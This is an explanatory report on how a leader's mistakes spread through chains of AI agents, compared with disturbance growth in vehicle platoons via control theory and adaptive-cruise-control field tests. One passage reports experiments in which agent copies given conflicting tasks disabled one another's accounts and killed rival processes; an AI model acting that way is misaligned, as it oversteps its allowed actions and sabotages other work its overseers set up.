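# One person steering many automated agents, and how the leader's mistakes spread

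## What does it mean for one person to lead a chain of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model (a system that learns from text how to produce text) in a loop to pursue a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, in which the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. One person can now start many agents at once, or give an order to one agent that splits up the work and hands the parts to others.

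A person who leads a chain of AI agents sets a goal and leaves the steps to the agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes how this differs from ordinary software: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An agent that starts from a wrong number will therefore repeat it and also use it to decide what to look up, what to calculate and what to pass on. The question is when such a mistake grows or fades as it passes from agent to agent, and which design choices determine this.

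### A wrong figure at the top

Suppose a person wants a short report on an aircraft manufacturer. She tells a planning agent that the company's cost of goods sold (what it spent making the products it sold) was $71.2 billion last year. The true figure is $63.1 billion. The planning agent has no reason to look up a number she supplied, so it puts the number in the brief. A researcher agent gathers material around it. An analyst agent compares it with the year before and reports a rise of 8.3%. A writer agent turns the rise into a sentence about cost pressures and disrupted supply chains. Then a reviewer agent checks the report. It has no company filings and can only check whether the text is consistent, so it approves the report.

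The numbers and most of the steps come from an illustration in *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), where the mistake first appears in the researcher agent's output rather than in the person's order. Based on the illustration's numbers, the previous year's cost must have been about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4%. The person's figure was off by 13%, so the finished report explains an increase when the cost actually fell.

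She is the leader, the person who sets goals, premises and constraints for a group of automated agents. A follower is any agent, robot or vehicle that acts on what it receives from the leader or from another follower. The planning agent gives orders, but it is also a follower because its orders derive from hers. Upstream means closer to the leader along the path that instructions take, and downstream means further away.

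The agents in the story form a relay, in which each one receives messages only from the one before it. In a broadcast, every follower receives the leader's message directly. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a broadcast in which the company's researchers gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. A message can be garbled at any handoff in a relay, but a broadcast delivers it intact, including any mistakes. If the person in the story had sent her wrong figure to every agent, the analyst and the writer could have compared notes and found that they agreed. This kind of mistake, called a common-mode error, reaches many followers at once, so they cannot correct one another by comparing results.

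### Gain, and what ten steps do to an error

Control engineers, who study how machines hold a speed or a distance, have a number for what a single handoff does to an error. The gain of a follower is the size of the deviation it passes on, divided by the size of the deviation it received. A follower with a gain of 0.5 halves the error, and one with a gain of 1 copies it. Gains multiply along a line, so if an error of size *e* enters at the top and each of *n* followers has the same gain *g*, the error that comes out at the bottom is

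*e* × *g*ⁿ

With ten followers and a gain of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9¹⁰, so the error shrinks to about 35% of its original size. With a gain of 1.1, the multiplier is 1.1¹⁰, so the error grows to about 2.6 times its original size. Hardly anyone watching a single exchange would notice whether an agent had cut an error by a tenth or increased it by a tenth, but after ten exchanges the second line's error is more than seven times as large as the first's. The $8.1 billion mistake in the story would become about $2.8 billion in the first case and $21 billion in the second.

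Gains will differ along a real line of agents, and one poor handoff can outweigh many good ones. Nine followers with a gain of 0.9 and one with a gain of 3 multiply the error by about 1.16, so it ends up larger than it began.

The sum only works if the deviation keeps the same unit all the way down the chain. In the story it starts as dollars, becomes a percentage and ends as a claim about supply chains, whose error has no unit. The formula also assumes that a follower treats large and small errors alike. The analyst agent would probably treat a cost of $712 billion as odd, but $71.2 billion is plausible for the industry, as Singh and Pawar point out. For language agents, then, it is usually easier to count how often a mistake survives than to measure how big it has become. Gain is still a useful way to think about them, but somebody has to choose what to measure.

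### Five kinds of leader error

The wrong cost figure is an example of a false premise, where the leader asks for the right thing but gets a fact wrong. A leader can also set the wrong goal, leave out a constraint, give an ambiguous order or send a correction at the wrong time.

If the leader sets the wrong goal, the agents may do exactly what the leader asked. A manager who wants more reliable software but tells a team of agents to finish as many code changes as possible will get many changes, but not necessarily more reliable software. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, a profile of the team behind Amazon Web Services' coding product Kiro, Doerrfeld (2026) warns that such counts are easy to game and suggests tracking how often the team has to roll changes back.

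A leader can also give agents goals that are reasonable individually but conflict with one another. Anthropic's researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of server software, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The leader made the same error in every run, so the amount of damage depended heavily on the agents.

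Anthropic's example of a missing constraint is the order "buy me new shoes". It leaves out the size, budget and date, which a human assistant would fill in or ask about. An agent that takes the order literally may buy shoes that don't fit.

An order like "Archive the old customer records" is ambiguous. It could mean moving them to cheaper storage and keeping them searchable, or taking them out of the live system altogether. If thirty agents split between the two readings, the disagreement might alert somebody, but agents built on the same model may not split. In Anthropic's experiments, when 30 such agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. If copies of a model interpret orders as uniformly as they pick names, most of them could misread an ambiguous order in the same way.

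A correction can be accurate but badly timed. Suppose the person in the story notices her slip after the writer agent has begun, and sends the right figure only to the analyst. The analyst's table now shows a fall in costs, while the writer's draft still explains a rise. How much harm the delay does depends on how hard the work is to undo. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, uses Amazon's distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are hard to reverse. She told Doerrfeld that the way Kiro handles memory is a one-way door, because users come to rely on it. A leader who changes her mind about an optional add-on has much less to repair.

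Skilled people make these mistakes too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* examines 129 moments from early 2026 when the company's researchers, working with its model Claude on an open-ended problem, took the session off course. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in April to be better than the human's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic picked these moments because the human's choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't measure how often researchers go wrong or whether people or models have better judgment overall. It suggests that a follower sometimes has enough information to improve on its leader's instruction.

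### Errors that start lower down

Many mistakes in agent systems have nothing to do with the leader. An agent can misread a table or invent a source. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing a batch of results from an internal model, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

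An error like this spreads downstream much as a leader's error does, but it is easier to catch because something upstream usually contradicts it. If the researcher agent writes $71.2 billion when the figure in the company filing is $63.1 billion, anyone who compares the two will see the mistake. If the leader puts $71.2 billion in the brief, every agent will pass a check on whether it followed its instructions, so someone has to check the brief against the filing itself. Such an outside source often exists when the leader's error is a false premise, but when the error is a wrong goal, there may be nothing to consult except the leader.

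A leader's errors and the agents' own errors are sometimes hard to tell apart. If a planning agent garbles a correct order, the result looks just like a leader error to the agents below it. And since copies of one model tend to act alike, many followers can make the same bad decision under a good order, which is a common-mode error that the leader didn't cause.

### How people direct agents in 2026

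Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses. The orchestrator, or lead agent, plans the work, delegates parts of it and combines the results. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, uses this pattern. Its main agent writes code itself and sends subagents to search a large codebase or investigate separate questions. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns condensed findings. When one subagent discovers something that another needs, the orchestrator has to pass it on, and Anthropic warns that important details are often lost after several such handoffs.

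In looser arrangements, agents in a team can take tasks from a common queue and work on them for long periods, or a group can work without a coordinator by reading from and writing to a shared store. If the store's first entry contained a false premise, every agent could read it at once instead of receiving it through a chain of other agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent needs for an equivalent task.

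Software engineers have gone furthest in running agents side by side. Kam told Doerrfeld that a single engineer on the Kiro team may run as many as 50 at once, with agents planning, writing, reviewing and fixing code. She said that without planning, an agent produces something that suits its own task and is "not great for everyone else". Her engineers therefore spend much of their time dividing up the work and writing down team conventions, so that each agent can run with as little interruption as possible. This makes sense, but it also means the leader makes decisions earlier and has fewer chances to notice a wrong one.

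Fifty is the top of the range for one team, but OpenAI has published figures for a whole research organisation. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI writes that by the company's November report, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. An average of 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of running, which two agents could cover by working around the clock. OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents also included subagents that the researcher had not started directly. If the November count does too, a researcher with a peak of four agents may have been directly instructing fewer than four.

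Agent use is rising fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that estimate on what the usage would cost at list prices. People still often steer the agents. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. By October, agents were finishing 35% of tasks of that length without intervention, up from 13% in March, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI writes that people continue to set its research priorities.

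Some runs go on for much longer with hardly any steering. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked for a combined 800 hours on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so a flaw in those rules would have affected all 800 hours of work. Reid and colleagues note that early errors in long-horizon planning compound over every later step. In Foster's view, the overseer's job in such systems becomes deciding where to direct attention.

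The leader's wording does not always matter so much. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given prescribed roles, and some had an agent as chief executive. The games were bad in all three cases.

Three bodies of research bear on how a leader's mistake spreads, but none was designed to answer the whole question. Control theorists who study vehicle platoons, lines of cars or trucks that follow one another automatically, measure whether a disturbance in speed or spacing grows from one vehicle to the next. If it does not grow, the line has string stability. The leader is the first vehicle, and the followers don't have to interpret orders. Researchers on human-robot teams measure fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct before their performance falls below a set level. Their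 experiments provide more evidence about the overloaded person than about mistakes that pass from one machine to another. Fault-injection studies of language-model pipelines, including Singh and Pawar's, plant a false statement and count how often it reaches the final text. The agents in those studies read and rewrite what they receive, but Singh and Pawar planted their errors after the first agent had finished, and their pipeline had no person at the top who could make or catch the mistake.

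## When does a disturbance grow as it passes down a line of followers?

Each follower in a vehicle platoon measures the vehicle ahead and adjusts its speed. Suppose the leader brakes for a moment, then returns to its old speed. The car behind reacts a little late and brakes slightly harder to make up for it, so the next car has to respond to a larger drop in speed. Far enough down the line, the drop can become a full stop, even though every car is working as designed.

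Li and Orosz (2016), in *Dynamics of Heterogeneous Connected Vehicle Systems*, distinguish plant stability from string stability. A vehicle has plant stability if it settles into steady driving when nothing ahead disturbs it, and string stability if it weakens disturbances from ahead. Every vehicle in a line can have plant stability and still amplify those disturbances. Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, briefly disturbed the first vehicle in a simulated line and recorded the last vehicle's response. The line settled again at every length, but the peak of the response kept rising as the line was lengthened from 5 vehicles to 100.

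### The gain of one follower

Take a follower with a simple control law:

acceleration = *kp* × (gap error) + *kv* × (speed difference)

The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired gap, and the speed difference is the speed of the car ahead minus the follower's own. The constants *kp* and *kv* set how strongly the follower reacts to each. The desired gap is a fixed distance plus *h* times the follower's speed, where *h* is the time gap in seconds. At 25 metres per second, a time gap of 1 second adds 25 metres. If *h* is zero, the desired gap is the same at any speed, which engineers call constant spacing.

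Any passing disturbance is a sum of faster and slower oscillations, and a follower's gain is different for each. Engineers give the frequency ω of an oscillation in radians per second. At 1 radian per second, a full swing takes about 6.3 seconds. Let *X*₁ be how far the car ahead has strayed from its place in steady traffic, and *X*₂ how far the follower has strayed from its own. In the usual notation, multiplying by *s* means taking the rate of change, so *sX* is a speed and *s*²*X* an acceleration. The control law becomes

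*s*²*X*₂ = *kp*(*X*₁ − *X*₂ − *h s X*₂) + *kv*(*s X*₁ − *s X*₂)

and collecting the terms gives the follower's transfer function, the ratio of what comes out to what goes in:

*X*₂ / *X*₁ = (*kv s* + *kp*) / (*s*² + (*kv* + *kp h*)*s* + *kp*)

To find the gain at frequency ω, replace *s* with *j*ω, where *j* is the square root of −1, and take the magnitude. The square of the gain is

(*kv*²ω² + *kp*²) / ((*kp* − ω²)² + (*kv* + *kp h*)²ω²)

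The gain is at most 1 when the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling *kp*² and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + *kp*(*kp h*² + 2*kv h* − 2) ≥ 0

Slow oscillations count too, so ω² can be as close to zero as you like and can't be relied on to rescue the sum. The inequality therefore holds at every frequency exactly when

*kp h*² + 2*kv h* ≥ 2

If *kp* = *kv* = 1 and the leader oscillates at 1 radian per second, constant spacing gives a gain of √2, or 1.41, so ten followers multiply the disturbance by 32. A time gap of 1 second gives a gain of 1/√2, or 0.71, so ten followers divide the disturbance by 32. For these values of *kp* and *kv*, the threshold time gap is 0.73 seconds, the solution of *h*² + 2*h* = 2.

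| Time gap | Gain at 1 radian per second | Highest gain at any frequency | Highest multiplier after ten followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.41 | 1.47 | 46 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.7 |
| 0.73 s | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 s | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who tested the line in the half-second row only at 1 radian per second would see each follower shrink the disturbance and might approve the line. But a slower swing, lasting about 11 seconds, grows by 6% per car, so a hundred followers would multiply it by nearly 250.

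Each of these cars has plant stability for any positive *kp* and *kv*. In the constant-spacing case, a follower's swings shrink by about 63% every two seconds once the car ahead drives steadily. Testing the cars one at a time would therefore reveal no problem.

The highest gain never drops below 1, however long the time gap, because the gain approaches 1 as the oscillation gets slower. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons*, explain that a gain of 1 at zero frequency lets a follower track a constant signal from the vehicle ahead. It also means that if the leader settles at 30 metres per second instead of 25, every follower ends up at 30. String stability protects a line against errors that come and go, but even a perfectly string-stable line passes on a constant error in full. The wrong cost figure in the aircraft-manufacturer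 example stayed wrong throughout, so it is closer to a steady wrong speed.

### Why constant spacing amplifies

With *h* = 0 the condition becomes 0 ≥ 2, so no choice of *kp* and *kv* satisfies it. *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) proves that no control law in a broad class can prevent disturbances from growing in this case. It assumes that all the vehicles have the same linear dynamics and use the same linear control law, that the control input acts on acceleration (so the path from input to position contains two integrations), and that the desired spacing is constant. Each follower knows only its distance to the car ahead, but the law may use how fast that distance is changing. The result therefore covers the *kv* term above and more elaborate linear laws.

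When the cars swing slowly forward and back relative to steady traffic, the follower has to slow down at its furthest forward point to turn back. The two cars' speeds are almost equal at that moment, so it slows down only if its gap is too short, which means it has moved further forward than the car ahead. The follower's swing must therefore be wider. This argument fails with a time gap, because the follower then trails in time. The car ahead has already started back when the follower reaches its furthest point, so the gap can be short even though the follower's swing is smaller.

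The proof replaces this picture with an integral. If *T* is the follower's transfer function, then under these assumptions any controller that keeps the individual vehicle stable must satisfy

∫ ln|*T*(*j*ω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the gain is below 1 and positive where it is above 1. A car can't follow a very rapid oscillation, so the logarithm is negative at high frequencies. The integral can reach zero only if the gain rises above 1 at other frequencies. Better tuning can spread the amplification out or move it to another frequency, but can't remove it. The factor 1/ω² gives high frequencies little weight, so the required amplification can be quite small. Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller*, give the exact value of the integral. It is zero for well-behaved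 dynamics and positive for some others, which need even more amplification.

In Seiler and colleagues' example, with a slight actuator lag, the gain peaks at 1.21 at a frequency of 0.93 radians per second. Ten handoffs from one car to the next at that gain would multiply an oscillation by 6.7. They also simulated five cars starting from rest, with a desired spacing of 5 metres, behind a leader that accelerated to 20 metres per second in 12 seconds. The cars furthest from the leader had the largest peak spacing errors. Seiler and colleagues proved that, in a long enough line, the effect of a disturbance on the spacing errors can exceed any given limit.

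Engineers have found ways to avoid nearly every assumption behind the impossibility result. One assumption is constant spacing, which no longer holds when followers keep a time gap instead. Farnam and Sarlette point out that the time gap removes one of the two integrations from the loop, so the integral constraint no longer applies. Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, describe the same effect as a filter, where a follower that keeps a perfect time gap traces a smoothed version of the motion of the vehicle ahead. In the worked example, with *kp*, *kv* and *h* all equal to 1, the transfer function simplifies to 1/(*s* + 1), the standard smoothing filter.

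The filter smooths deliberate changes along with accidental ones. Besselink and Johansson consider trucks on a hill, where the leader has good reason to slow down at a particular place. With a time gap, the trucks behind change speed at other places, and the spacing rule may require a truck to go faster than its engine can manage on the slope. They propose instead that each truck repeat the motion of the one ahead after a fixed delay, so that all of them slow down at the same point on the road. The controller then corrects departures from this shared speed profile. This works if the profile is right, but a leader error in it would reach every truck at full size.

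Radio contact with the car ahead is not enough on its own. Qiu and colleagues add the predecessor's acceleration, sent by radio, to a constant-spacing controller and show that with identical settings on every vehicle the best possible gain is exactly 1. Any small imperfection could tip such a line into amplification. Farnam and Sarlette also find that imperfect communication between neighbours doesn't give string stability at constant spacing. (Sending the leader's position to every follower does get around the constraint.)

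Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting settings differ between vehicles. Under their conditions, each vehicle's gap errors are no larger than those ahead of it, provided that vehicles further back react more strongly. If the other settings stay fixed, the weight on the speed difference must grow roughly with the square root of a vehicle's place in line, so the hundredth follower needs about ten times the weight of the first. An older scheme without radio needed weights that grew in direct proportion to place in line, and allowed some amplification inside the platoon.

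Designers can also accept the amplification and limit the number of followers. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, want cars to pull away from a traffic light less than 3 metres apart so that more get through each green phase. They simulated 30 identical cars behind a leader accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. With their tightest constant-spacing controller, the peak acceleration demanded of each car was 3.6% higher than that of the car ahead. At that rate, the demand would reach the controller's ceiling of 4 metres per second squared after about 20 followers. With a looser constant-spacing controller, the demand grew by 1.8% per car and would reach the ceiling after about 39 followers. A time gap of only 0.05 seconds eliminated the growth, but the extra spacing along the whole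 line then peaked at 17.5 metres instead of 2.3.

Their design keeps the line short by counting cars. Each car adds one to the number of cars ahead of it and sends the result to the car behind. A car that receives a count above the limit switches to a time gap, which starts a new platoon. The designers therefore don't need a gain below 1 everywhere, as long as they can guarantee that the line ends before the disturbance grows too large.

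### What the different definitions guarantee

The test so far, whether the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, is the energy definition. The energy of a deviation is its square, added up over time, and a follower that passes the test never passes on more energy than it received. The peak deviation can still grow, however. With *kp* = *kv* = 1 and the threshold time gap of 0.73 seconds, if the leader's speed suddenly rises by 10 metres per second, the first follower's speed rises by about 10.2 metres per second before it settles. This follower needs a time gap of one second to rule out any growth in the peak.

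Stüdli and colleagues reproduce a more extreme case in which each vehicle responds twice as fast as the one before it. The initial peak of the disturbance rises as the line gets longer, but it fades so much faster that the energy stays bounded. Whether such a line is string stable therefore depends on whether the definition uses peak or energy. Peak is surely more relevant for a car following 3 metres behind another, but it isn't enough to establish safety. Massow and colleagues note that avoiding a collision depends on braking capability, delays and the initial difference in speed as well as attenuation.

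Li and Orosz use another definition, head-to-tail string stability, which requires the last vehicle to oscillate less than the first but lets vehicles in between amplify the disturbance. Three followers with gains of 1.4, 1.4 and 0.4 would pass, because the product is 0.78, even though the second follower swings almost twice as far as the leader. This definition suits mixed traffic, where engineers can design how the automated cars respond but not how the human drivers around them do. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) applies it to a platoon that helps to absorb traffic jams. In a line of identical vehicles that each react only to the one ahead, it gives the same result as checking each vehicle, since the head-to-tail gain is the single gain multiplied by itself. In a mixed line, it shows whether the disturbance has shrunk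 by the end, but not whether vehicles in the middle might crash.

These tests mostly assume one disturbance entering at the front, but real followers add errors of their own. Besselink and Johansson define a version that allows a disturbance on every vehicle and requires a bound on the peak deviation that doesn't depend on the number of vehicles. They prove that such a bound exists if each vehicle's response to the one ahead has a peak gain strictly below 1. Suppose every follower contributes an error of size *w* and passes on a fraction *g* of what it receives. The deviation at the end of a long line is then at most *w*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …), which is *w*/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1. With *g* = 0.9 the deviation never exceeds 10*w*, but with *g* = 1 each follower can add another *w*, so no single bound holds for lines of every length.

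The energy definition has a similar stronger form, in which all the vehicles are disturbed and their errors are added together. Farnam and Sarlette show that a time gap with a two-term controller like the one above limits the effect of a single disturbance but fails this stronger test. Adding a third term, which responds to the accumulated gap error, makes the line pass both. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) draws the same distinction for steering. An earlier definition required only that errors shrink from one vehicle to the next when each vehicle starts in its proper place and nothing else disturbs it. The new definition allows initial errors and local disturbances, and requires bounds that hold at any platoon length.

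Whether a disturbance counts as growing also depends on what is measured. In *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026), one of the steering strategies passes when the measured error is the sideways deviation alone and fails when the measure combines several tracking errors. Wang (2018), in *Infrastructure assisted adaptive driving to stabilise heterogeneous vehicle strings*, remarks that tests based on speed and tests based on gaps agree only when the vehicles are identical. Qiu and colleagues' design guarantees stability for gap errors, but their formula for speed still gives a gain slightly above 1 for slow oscillations whenever a vehicle's controller gives less than full weight to the predecessor's acceleration, so the speeds swing a little wider from car to car while the gaps stay under control. Choosing the right quantity is unlikely to be easier for a chain of language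 agents than for cars, where everything is a distance or a speed.

### What delay does

The worked example assumed that a follower acts instantly. Suppose its acceleration lags the command by half a second, with *kp*, *kv* and *h* still at 1. At 1 radian per second the gain is 0.93, still below 1. At 2.35 radians per second, where each full swing takes under three seconds, the gain is about 2.1, and ten followers would multiply the disturbance nearly 2,000 times. Each car on its own still settles, but the disturbance grows down the line because each follower reacts strongly to a situation that has already changed, so part of its correction comes when the opposite is needed.

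Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, turn this into a rule. For a follower without radio their first requirement is the inequality derived above, which makes the follower react strongly enough. Delay adds a second requirement, which limits how strongly it may react:

*kv* + *kp h* ≤ 1/(2τ)

where τ is the longest delay the designer expects. Settings that meet both exist only when the time gap is more than twice the delay, so a half-second delay calls for a gap of more than one second. Even then the follower has to be gentle. At a time gap of 1.1 seconds, *kv* = 0.9 and *kp* = 0.05 satisfy both requirements, whereas *kp* = *kv* = 1 breaks the upper limit by a factor of two. With *kp* at 0.05, a gap that is a whole metre too long produces an acceleration of just 5 centimetres per second squared.

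Better information shortens the time gap a follower needs. For a half-second delay, Ma and colleagues' minimum falls from 1 second to 0.67 if the follower also receives the acceleration of the car ahead and gives it a weight of one half. It falls further if the follower receives data from several cars ahead. Li and Orosz put human reaction time at 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, so if human drivers also need a gap of twice their delay, they would need between 0.8 and 2 seconds.

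Wang separates the delay in sensing from the lag in the engine or brakes, and also finds that they make string stability harder to achieve. When both are zero, his condition reduces to the threshold in the worked example. He warns that studies that leave out either one may overrate their controllers.

There is no single safe time gap. In simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew down the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but did not grow at gaps above 0.4 seconds. In Massow and colleagues' simulations, a gap of 0.05 seconds was enough to stop peak acceleration demand from growing. The studies use different controllers, delays and driving patterns, and measure different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Tests on real roads have produced some less reassuring results than these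 simulations.

### Looking behind as well as ahead

In all the lines above, information flows one way. In bidirectional control, each vehicle also responds to the one behind it, as when a driver glances in the mirror and eases forward because the car behind is too close. Seiler and colleagues analyzed this for constant spacing, with each vehicle giving equal weight to the gap in front and the gap behind. They proved that the worst-case effect of disturbances on the spacing errors still grows without limit as the line gets longer, at least for controllers that don't respond to accumulated error.

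This happens because the line behaves much like a row of carriages joined by springs. Suppose a steady headwind holds back every follower by the same amount. The last gap has to stretch enough to pull one follower, the gap before it enough to pull two, and the gap behind the leader enough to pull all of them. With 50 followers, the error in the front gap is 50 times the error in the last one. The error grows in proportion to the length of the line, which is milder than the repeated multiplication in a one-way line. Seiler and colleagues left open whether responding to accumulated error would prevent this growth.

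Errors that start with the leader are easier to contain. Farnam and Sarlette cite work showing that a bidirectional line can keep a disturbance to the leader from growing without limit, even with constant spacing and no knowledge of absolute speed. A one-way line can't do this under the assumptions behind the integral constraint. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) gives a sufficient condition for keeping peak deviations bounded when the vehicles differ and weigh the two directions unequally. The condition allows engineers to design each vehicle's controller separately.

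However, this protection depends on where the disturbance starts. Stüdli and colleagues let the vehicles from their amplifying one-way line react in both directions. When they disturbed the first vehicle, the last vehicle's peak no longer rose with the length of the line, but when they disturbed the last vehicle, the first vehicle's peak kept rising as they added vehicles. The link that lets followers restrain an error from the front also carries errors from the back to the front.

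## What happened when real vehicles followed one another?

A line of cars can jam without any mistake by a leader. Yuki Sugiyama's research group in Japan spaced 22 cars evenly around a circular track 230 metres long and asked the drivers to keep to 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), a news release from the Institute of Physics. The track had no junctions or bottlenecks. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (2009) that traffic flowed evenly at first, but a jam formed after roughly 10 minutes. Small variations in ordinary driving had grown as they passed backwards from car to car, until some cars briefly had to stop.

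### Cars with adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control uses a radar or lidar (a laser range-finder) to keep a car at a time gap that its driver picks from a few settings. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting, even though keeping a time gap can make a line string stable.

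Because the researchers couldn't inspect the manufacturers' software, they had each car follow a lead car through planned speed changes. They then fitted the control law from the previous section, plus a delay, to the following car's response. Under that law, *kp h*² + 2*kv h* must be at least 2. With the fitted values, the sum is between 0.30 and 0.89 for the 14 combinations of car and setting, and delay makes the requirement stricter. A longer gap helped less than it should have, because every car also reacted more weakly to speed differences at its longest setting.

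Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled vehicle, all at the shortest following setting, and slowed the leader from 50 mph to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last car slowed by 25 mph, about four times the leader's 6 mph, an average gain of 1.23 per car. Its cruise control doesn't work below 25 mph, so it switched off and left the driver to handle the largest disturbance in the line. In a simulation based on the two-car tests, the last car slowed only to about 34 mph, so testing cars in pairs had underestimated how much the disturbance would grow.

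*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2015 electric car failed the general test for string stability but could still damp some disturbances in platoons of moderate size. Human drivers may amplify disturbances faster than these adaptive cruise control systems do, according to the seven-model study.

The same growth appeared on a public motorway. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (2014), Milanés, Shladover and colleagues drove four identical Infiniti cars in a line, with the leader following a programmed series of speed changes. When the leader braked at 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity), the fourth car at first kept speeding up, then braked at 0.3 g. The manufacturer had considered string stability, and the system was more stable than some of its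 competitors. But changing the settings to improve string stability might make the car less pleasant to drive behind a single vehicle, which is how most buyers will judge it.

### What radio links changed

Milanés and colleagues repeated the speed changes with radio links between the cars. Each follower received the target speed of the car ahead, so it could start to respond before that car's speed had changed. It also adjusted its distance from the first car in the line. The fourth car braked at less than 0.1 g, even though the gap between cars was 0.6 seconds instead of 1.1. The test introduced both kinds of information together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from getting information directly from the first car.

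In *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014) used the four cars' responses to simulate longer lines. When cars without radio links followed a leader that slowed from 30 metres per second to 26, the fifth car slowed to 20, and the tenth would have stopped if everyone had left the system on. Ten radio-linked cars followed the leader without amplifying its speed changes. In a mixed line, two followers without links enlarged the speed swings and the seven linked cars behind them reduced them again, so good handoffs can correct errors that bad ones have amplified, at least in simulation.

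Earlier simulations had given better results because they left out the delays in real sensors, engines and brakes. Milanés and Shladover installed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers often use to represent adaptive cruise control, in one of the real cars. With it, the car responded even later than with the factory system and never settled at the requested gap.

Radio links can fail too. The motorway tests lost very few messages, so they don't show how the line would behave with a poor connection. Milanés and colleagues list unreliable communication among the main problems at a 2011 competition in which nine research vehicles tried to drive as a two-lane platoon.

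### One steady car on a ring

If most drivers amplify disturbances, a few vehicles that damp them might be enough to calm the rest. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) recreated the Japanese experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. They controlled the speed of one car and told the other drivers to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic deliberately. This instruction may also have made waves more likely than in ordinary driving.

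In all three runs, waves appeared within three minutes. In the first run, the researchers then switched one car to a controller that held a set speed unless safety required it to slow down. A car that drives at the average speed of the traffic covers the same distance as its neighbours without stopping and starting as they do. The researchers chose the set speed and changed it during the run.

| Controlled car's set speed | Standard deviation of all cars' speeds | Hard-braking events per car per km | Cars per hour |
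|---|---|---|---|
| No control, wave present | 3.31 m/s | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 6.5 m/s | 1.69 m/s | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 7.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 2.50 | 1,952 |

At 7.5 metres per second, hard braking almost disappeared and fuel use was 42.5% lower than during the wave. When the researchers raised the set speed by half a metre per second, it exceeded the speed of the traffic, so the controlled car kept having to slow down for the car ahead, and a wave returned. This is close to a leader error in the sense used here, because the controller worked correctly but its set speed was about 7% too high. Returning to 7.5 damped the wave again. But the researchers tested the speeds one after another in a single run, so the row for 6.5 includes some of the time that the original wave took to fade.

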